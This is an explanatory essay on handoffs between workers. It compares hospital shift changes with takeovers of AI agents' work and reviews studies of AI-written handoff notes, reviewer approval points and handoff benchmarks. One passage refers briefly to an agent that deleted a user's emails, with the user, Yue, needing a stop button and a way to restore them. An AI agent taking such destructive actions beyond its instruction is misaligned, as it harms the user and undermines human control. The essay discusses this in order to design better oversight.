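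Sometimes a person has to take over all the driving from an automated car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who had to move a Waymo during the response to a shooting. He took about 30 seconds to get into the front seat, then nearly a minute more to switch off the automation and drive to a nearby garage with advice from Waymo's staff. Drivers in a simulator take over in a few seconds, but the officer took far longer because he first had to find out how. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars, but an officer at a shooting also has to attend to other things.

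An office agent's work can usually wait. When the agent calls someone, it should stop anything that is hard to undo and leave the rest as it is. Responsibility passes when the person explicitly accepts it, as in a handoff between people. Until then, someone else has to answer for the agent's work, because a program cannot be held to account. The obvious choice is the person who started the agent or a colleague named in advance.

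The person also needs to see more than the agent's question. Yue, for example, would have benefited from a single screen with a stop button, her original instruction in her own words, the commands still running, and a list of the deleted emails with a way to restore them. A summary of the agent's reasoning would have been much less urgent and would have encouraged her to see the problem as the agent did, so it makes sense to show what has happened first and the explanation afterwards.

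### Taking over an agent's code

A programmer who takes over an agent's code can see the work itself, unlike a helper watching a video. But the code may not show which choices the customer made and which the agent guessed. In the script for the cube, the stiffness of the material is 200,000 megapascals, a normal value for steel. The customer didn't specify steel, but the line would look the same if they had. A reviewer could easily miss the guess because the line is valid code.

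A list of the agent's assumptions would help the person taking over more than a description of what each function does, because the code already shows that. The person also needs to know what has already failed. MarkovSim keeps a folder for every attempt at a step, with the script, the results of the checks and a note on what went wrong. In one run, defining part of a model took four attempts, and anyone who took over after the third could have seen which fixes not to try again.

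MarkovSim also hints at where a reviewer's time is best spent. A reviewer checked the scripts, the model and the results at various points and made 27 corrections. All of them concerned the engineering, such as the direction of a load, rather than the software. The agent could run its own code and fix what broke, but no error message appears when a load points the wrong way. However, the reviewer was another AI model, so the result doesn't show how long a programmer would need to understand such code or how many faults they would miss.

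### When AI writes the note between two people

An AI system can also write the note while people do the rest of the handoff. Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* for patients moving from the emergency department to a ward at a New York hospital. They trained Llama 2, an open-weight model, on the records of 1,500 patients. Three senior emergency doctors then rated two notes for each of 50 other patients, one by the AI system and one by the patient's own doctors, on scales from 1 to 5.

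| Measure | AI-written notes | Doctors' notes |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Completeness | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Readability | 4.00 | 4.64 |
| Correctness | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Patient safety | 4.06 | 4.50 |
| Rate of incorrectness | 9.6% | 2.0% |

The AI-written notes were worse than the doctors' on every measure, though only slightly on most. None received the lowest safety score, which meant a risk to life. They received the second-lowest score in 11 of 150 overall safety ratings, compared with one of 150 for the doctors' notes.

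The raters saw a safety risk from invented facts in only 5 of 150 ratings, and the risk was always slight. They saw some risk from faulty logic in 36 ratings, compared with 4 for the doctors' notes. For the woman on warfarin, a note with faulty logic might correctly report the missing dose and the clotting result but conclude that someone should give the dose now. A reader who checks each fact against the chart could miss the error.

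The model could take in only 4,096 tokens, so another program first selected the sentences most likely to matter. Anything that program left out could not appear in the note. Current models can read far more, and the error rates from this study are probably out of date.

The three raters had also helped to design the system and edit its training notes, and a company, Abstractive Health, took part in the research. Either could have biased the results towards the AI system, but it still did worse in the comparison. No ward doctor used the notes to treat a patient, so the safety scores are estimates of what might have happened.

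Automatic scoring gave the opposite result. The AI system scored 0.32 and the doctors 0.09 on a measure of how many two-word sequences a note shares with a reference note. The reference notes were edited in the same way as the model's training notes, so the score partly measured how well the model had copied their style.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared notes that doctors in South Korea wrote with and without an AI draft, using 50 cases. The notes written with AI help were more complete, correct, concise and useful, and the median writing time fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds. These notes were for patients leaving the emergency department, so the result may not hold for handoffs in which a patient's treatment is still changing.

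Thirty-two seconds is enough to read a short draft and fix an obvious mistake, but hardly enough to go back through a chart. Omissions are the hardest errors to catch because the draft contains no sign of them. The sender is therefore the best person to check the draft, because they have seen the patient and may remember what is missing, while the receiver has only the note. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) cites a study in which emergency staff found omissions and misleading descriptions in AI-written handoff summaries. It also cites a nursing handoff system, used at several hospitals, that saved time on paperwork while requiring nurses to verify every note.

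A drafted note may save a nurse time, but if she only glances at it before accepting it, she may be less able to answer the receiver's questions. Writing the note herself would have made her think about the patient. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, even reading from a sheet seemed to refresh the anaesthetists' memory of their own patient.

### Approving a plan before the agent goes on

An agent can also return work to a person at fixed points, before it has done too much of the work. In MarkovSim, an engineer approves the description of the problem and then the plan, which gives each step an objective, a method and a way to check the result.

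The engineer can catch a bad choice while it is still a line in a document, and she knows exactly which document the next agent will use. In a chat, she might approve a plan that compaction later rewrites or drops. The interruptions are also manageable. Engineers did 134 reviews over 18 test runs, or about seven per run, including those during the building stage, although a single run could involve several hundred calls to the model.

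The reviewer approved the work in 107 of the 134 reviews and corrected it in the other 27. Of the 18 runs, 16 produced an answer within 10% of the published one. The developers didn't run the system without reviews, so nobody knows how many of those 16 runs would have missed that range without the corrections.

The test also replaced the engineer with an AI model more capable than the one doing the work. Each review went to a fresh copy with no memory of earlier reviews. This made the test consistent, but it removed the main weakness of human approval, which is that people stop reading when the work is usually fine. Someone who approved everything without reading it would have agreed with the reviewer 107 times out of 134, so a high approval rate is not evidence that anyone is reading.

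The corrections were also unevenly spread. One problem needed none in three runs, while another needed three or four in every run. An engineer who had just approved three perfect runs of the first problem might reasonably check less carefully, and would then be less likely to catch the mistakes in the second.

Even a tireless reviewer can miss errors. In one failed run, the reported stress had the right size but the wrong sign, which confuses stretching with squeezing. Neither the agent's own checks nor the reviewer caught the error. The developers recommend adding more checks by ordinary programs, which apply the same test every time.

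The supervisors on Piper Alpha and at Texas City also signed for things that nobody had properly checked, so a signature gives little assurance unless the approver has had to examine the work. It would help to have fewer approval points and to place them at decisions that a lot of later work depends on. The document should start with the agent's assumptions and anything that has changed since the last approval. For the most important choices, the system could ask the engineer for her own answer before showing the agent's, much as a receiver restates the plan in his own words during a read-back. If she enters "downwards" for the load's direction and the plan has it pointing up, the system can stop the work without relying on her to spot the difference.

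## Testing whether a handoff works

The woman on warfarin may be well in the morning even if the handoff failed. If it worked, the night nurse learned from it that she must not be given the drug. But the day nurse may have forgotten to mention this, and the night nurse spent half an hour working it out from the chart and a call to the doctor. Or he may never have known, and was either too busy to do the ten o'clock drug round or gave her a tablet that happened not to make her bleed.

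With AI agents too, a finished job doesn't show that the handoff worked. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found that agents kept their scores while losing their rules. Sun and colleagues found that agents told to check for authorisation usually acted safely despite damaged notes.

### Setting up the test

Before the handoff, the tester needs a list of what the receiver must know afterward. Someone other than the sender should write it from the record, because a sender who has forgotten the ban on warfarin will leave it off the list too. The tester labels each item by type, such as fact, reason or constraint, and marks the few whose loss could do serious harm. The list doesn't need to cover everything. Robert Wears, an emergency doctor who studied handoffs, said in Relias Media's *Researchers provide new template for more effective handoffs* that the aim is to let the next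 person act safely.

The tester then questions the receiver before the work resumes. The tester can't judge the handoff from the note alone, because the receiver may skip part of it or misunderstand it. The questions shouldn't give away the answers, so the tester asks "What will you give this patient at ten o'clock?" rather than "Did she mention the ban on warfarin?", which reveals the ban. The tester grades each answer as right, wrong or missing, as Liu did for each fact in a note. A wrong answer is usually worse than a missing one, because a nurse who knows he hasn't heard something can look it up.

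Questioning people about a handoff changes what they do next. A nurse who can't answer a question about the handoff will go and find out, so the rest of his shift no longer shows what the handoff alone would have led to. A hospital can avoid this by questioning some receivers and only observing others. A developer can run two copies of an AI agent from the same context, question one and let the other do the job.

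The scores are hard to interpret without a comparison. In one comparison, the original worker carries on without a handoff and answers the same questions. If she can't answer one of them either, the information was already missing before the handoff. In another, the receiver gets the full record, which helps show whether a loss comes from the note or from the change of worker. In a third, the receiver gets only the work itself, which shows what he could have discovered without a note. Developers can run all these versions from one saved state. A ward can't treat the same patient several times, so it needs simulated patients or many similar handoffs.

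Once the work resumes, the tester measures the errors, the final outcome, and the extra time or steps the receiver needs. A broken constraint counts as an error even if it causes no harm.

### A worked audit of 50 items

In this example, one AI agent takes over a half-built online shop from another. These invented results show how many of the tester's 50 items the agent gets right in each version of the run.

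| Type of item | On the list | No handoff | Full record | Note | Files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 30 | 30 | 30 | 28 | 24 |
| Reasons | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Constraints | 10 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 49 | 48 | 42 | 26 |

With the note, the receiver has 42 of the 50 items, or 84%, but is missing half the constraints. The total is still high because most of the items are facts, which are easy to pass on. If the tester had listed 60 facts and 56 had arrived, the total would have risen to 87.5% with the same five constraints missing.

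The other columns help explain the result. The original agent had already lost one of the five constraints, so the handoff accounts for the other four. An agent with the full record kept those four, so the problem was the note. The note added only four facts to what the receiver could find in the files, but seven reasons and five constraints. A shorter note with fewer facts and all the constraints would have been more useful.

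Ten constraints are too few to estimate the survival rate precisely. If five of the ten survive the handoff, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 76%. If half survived across twenty similar handoffs with ten constraints each, the interval would narrow to roughly 43% to 57%, though it would be somewhat wider if constraints in the same note tend to be lost together.

Some items are also so important that losing even one means the handoff failed, regardless of the total score. An instruction to leave the payment system alone is an example. The tester should choose these items before seeing the results, to avoid the temptation to excuse a bad result.

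### What a takeover costs

The best example to follow for measuring extra work is the experiment by KC and Budathoki. They define handoff debt as the effort a successor spends rediscovering what its predecessor had already done or learned. They started an agent running on Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model, on 75 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They interrupted it at up to three points in each task: after its first change to the code, after the first test result, and after its first change following a failed test. All 75 tasks reached the first two points and 31 reached the third, for a total of 181 interruptions.

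At each interruption, the researchers froze the files and had a successor continue from them four times, each time with different information. In one version, the successor received only the original task. In the others, it also received the full record, a free-form note, or a structured note with fixed headings, including what remained uncertain and what might need undoing. The researchers used three models as successors, for a total of 2,172 takeovers. The table shows the share of jobs solved and the median number of events, which are actions by the agent or results returned to it.

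| What the successor received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4%, 99 events | 42.5%, 49 events | 34.3%, 175 events |
| Full record | 52.5%, 41 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 49.2%, 73 events |
| Free-form note | 51.4%, 53 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 123 events |
| Structured note | 50.8%, 55 events | 43.6%, 39 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

Passing on some account of the earlier work cut the median number of events by 20% to 59% and the median amount of text the successor had to process by 42% to 63%. The savings were smaller when KC and Budathoki compared each takeover with the files-only takeover from the same interruption. For Gemma with structured notes, the confidence interval for the saving ran from 1% to 18%. The counts leave out the work of writing the notes.

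Rediscovery was most expensive after a failed test, when a files-only successor needed a median of 122 events with Qwen and 191 with Devstral.

The gains in solved jobs were less consistent. With the full record, all three models solved more jobs, by 6 to 15 percentage points. With notes, only Devstral clearly solved more, and the gains of 1 to 5 points for Qwen and Gemma could be due to chance. Even the clearer results are a little less certain than reported, because the tests were run as if the 181 interruptions were independent, although they came from only 75 jobs.

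The solved rate also combines two different achievements, finishing a job and preserving one that is already solved. At 61 of the interruptions, the job was already solved. Devstral spoiled 14 of these solutions when given only the files, but just one when it also had a free-form note. That difference accounts for 13 of the 17 extra jobs it solved with free-form notes. Among the 110 jobs that simply needed finishing, the notes raised its successes only from 15 to 18. So the notes helped mainly by keeping Devstral from undoing good work, which can't be seen from the overall solved rate.

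Neither structured nor free-form notes were clearly better. In one job, only the structured note led to a solution, because it included the bug, the relevant test and the doubts about the first agent's partial fix. In another, the structured note left the test status unclear and the successor failed, while successors with the free-form note or the full record succeeded. The structured notes may also have had an unfair advantage. They included a label such as "unresolved; needs completion", which the first agent couldn't have known if it came from the benchmark's official tests. But structured notes did no better overall, so the label can't have helped much. The strongest argument for fixed headings is that a developer can easily check whether one is empty.

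Every successor produced the fewest events when given the full record, but the first prompt was then about 87,000 characters long, compared with 10,000 for a note. Qwen took more steps with either note than with the full record, yet processed less text in total. The full record's advantage seems to conflict with the results of Ganz and colleagues, whose stronger models did worse when they inherited a weaker model's history. But KC and Budathoki used models of similar size and told every successor to treat the earlier work as evidence to verify, so successors may have been less likely to carry over its mistakes.

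### Turning extra work into failure

A successor with unlimited time can make up for a poor note, so *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) limits how many actions the successor can take. The researchers collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in three out of three attempts, stopped one successful run of each partway through, and had a model compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary with only as many actions as the original run had left. For example, if a run took 40 actions and the researchers stopped it after 10, the agent got 30 more.

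The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks across the twelve models that wrote summaries, and 68.5% with summaries from the best one, Claude Opus 5. Some runs failed because the summary left something out and the agent used up its actions repeating work. Others failed because the summary presented a tentative finding as settled and the agent stopped too early. A tester should record these two kinds of failure separately, since a longer summary might fix the repeated work but not the false certainty.

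Lost information explains only part of the missing 43%. Two equally good runs of the same task rarely take exactly the same number of actions, so an agent with its full history would also sometimes run out of actions before finishing. Running that agent from the same point with the same cap would show how often this happens.

When Chen and colleagues stopped programming tasks three-quarters of the way through, agents given the partly finished files and a summary completed 86.1% of them. Agents given the files but no summary completed 71.9%, and those that had to start again from the original files, with the same few actions left, completed 15.6%. Most of the benefit of the handoff therefore came from the files. When the handoff came a quarter of the way through, the summary made no clear difference (64.0% with it and 66.7% without). Web searches leave no such files behind, and their success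 rate fell from 52.9% for early handoffs to 34.6% for late ones.

### Why hospitals have no standard measure

Hospital researchers have tried for decades to connect the features of a handoff with what happens to patients. In a 2012 review, Simon Foster and Tanja Manser found the evidence for such links too weak to support firm conclusions. *Shift-to-Shift Handoff Research* (Riesenberg, 2012) sorted studies of handoff training by what they had measured: whether trainees liked it, what they learned, whether they behaved differently or whether results improved. Only one study had measured behaviour, and none had measured results. Meanwhile, a search found 36 memory aids that hospitals had invented for handoffs.

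The evidence has improved since then, mostly because of the I-PASS studies. A later review for AHRQ concluded that I-PASS probably improves patients' outcomes, but found no evidence from more than one site for any other structured tool. Judging the quality of an individual handoff is harder. *Handover of Critical Patients in Urgent Care and Emergency Settings* found only three validated tools for assessing handoffs of critical patients in emergency departments, all with weaknesses. *Daily handover in surgery*, a review of 41 studies, linked new electronic handoff documents mostly with better procedures and benefits for staff.

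Opinions are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Riesenberg cites a 2011 survey in which half of more than 470,000 American hospital staff agreed that important information is often lost at shift changes. The survey can't show what was lost or whether it mattered. The Chicago interns rated their handoffs highly even when the most important point hadn't been conveyed.

Handoffs have no standard measure partly because people disagree about what a handoff is for. *Patient handoffs* (Patterson and Wears, 2010) reviewed about 400 articles and found seven purposes. The table pairs each purpose with a measure that might suit it, but these measures are illustrations and have not been tested as a set.

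| Purpose | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Passing on information | Share of listed items that the receiver gets right |
| Pointing out how this case differs from a typical one | Share of the unusual features that the receiver can name |
| Catching mistakes | Number of wrong assumptions that the two people correct |
| Passing on responsibility | Share of tasks for which both name the same owner |
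| Social contact | Whether the receiver feels able to ask a basic question |
| Keeping other specialists coordinated | Whether the pharmacist and the doctor know whom to ring |
| Maintaining the group's customs | Whether new staff soon hand over as the ward expects |

Improving one measure can make another worse. If a manager rewards short, uninterrupted handoffs, staff may pass on every item without stopping to question any. Wears's team began by counting minutes and interruptions because they expected to find weaknesses. They then found cases where the conversation had corrected a patient's care before anything went badly wrong, and had to rethink the project. Lane-Fall (2017), in *What is a handoff?*, repeats Patterson and Wears's warning against designing improvements only around information transfer.

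The audit of 50 items has the same limitation, because it covers only the first purpose and part of the second. A tester could check whether handoffs catch mistakes by planting one, which should be done in a simulation and never at a working fuel depot. For instance, the tester could misinform the sender about which pipeline is filling which tank and see whether the receiver notices.

### Signs to watch in daily work

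Few teams can audit every handoff, but they can look for repeated work afterwards. A receiver who repeats a test that the sender ran an hour ago may not have heard the result, or may not trust it. For AI agents, a program can count these repeats from the log. Some repeats are sensible, such as when an operator traces the pipework before starting a pump because the log could be wrong. The repeats worth investigating are those where nothing has changed and a mistake would do little harm. A low count doesn't prove that a handoff worked, because a receiver who believes a false note and checks nothing will have no repeats.

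Calls to a sender who has gone home are another sign that a handoff left something out, and their subjects are more useful than their number. If night nurses keep ringing to ask why someone stopped a drug, the briefing should include more of the reasons for decisions. A lack of calls doesn't show that the handoff worked, because a nurse may not want to wake a colleague and can't ask about a constraint he has never heard of. Wears approved of one hospital's rule that the sender must ring back after an hour, which gets around the reluctance to call and gives the ward a regular time to note what was missing.

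A ward shouldn't try to reduce the number of questions asked during the handoff itself. Patterson (2004) describes 16 shift changes among NASA staff in which people asked 75 questions. Eight were attempts to catch errors, such as "Do you know that for sure?"

During the first hour or two of a shift, receivers can also write down anything they had to discover for themselves and think the sender knew. This quickly catches omissions such as a missing test result. It also picks up some things nobody could have known, because patients and machines can change during the handoff. It misses losses that surface later, such as a forgotten limit on a payment system that nobody touches until the following week.

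One way to find tasks that nobody owns is to go through the open tasks an hour after the handoff and ask who is doing each one. The answer should be a single name, and the person named should agree. If the night nurse and the doctor each think the other is looking up the clotting result, this check can reveal the mistake while there is still time to look it up. It can't reveal a task that the sender never mentioned or wrote down, so the checker should occasionally rebuild the list from the full record.
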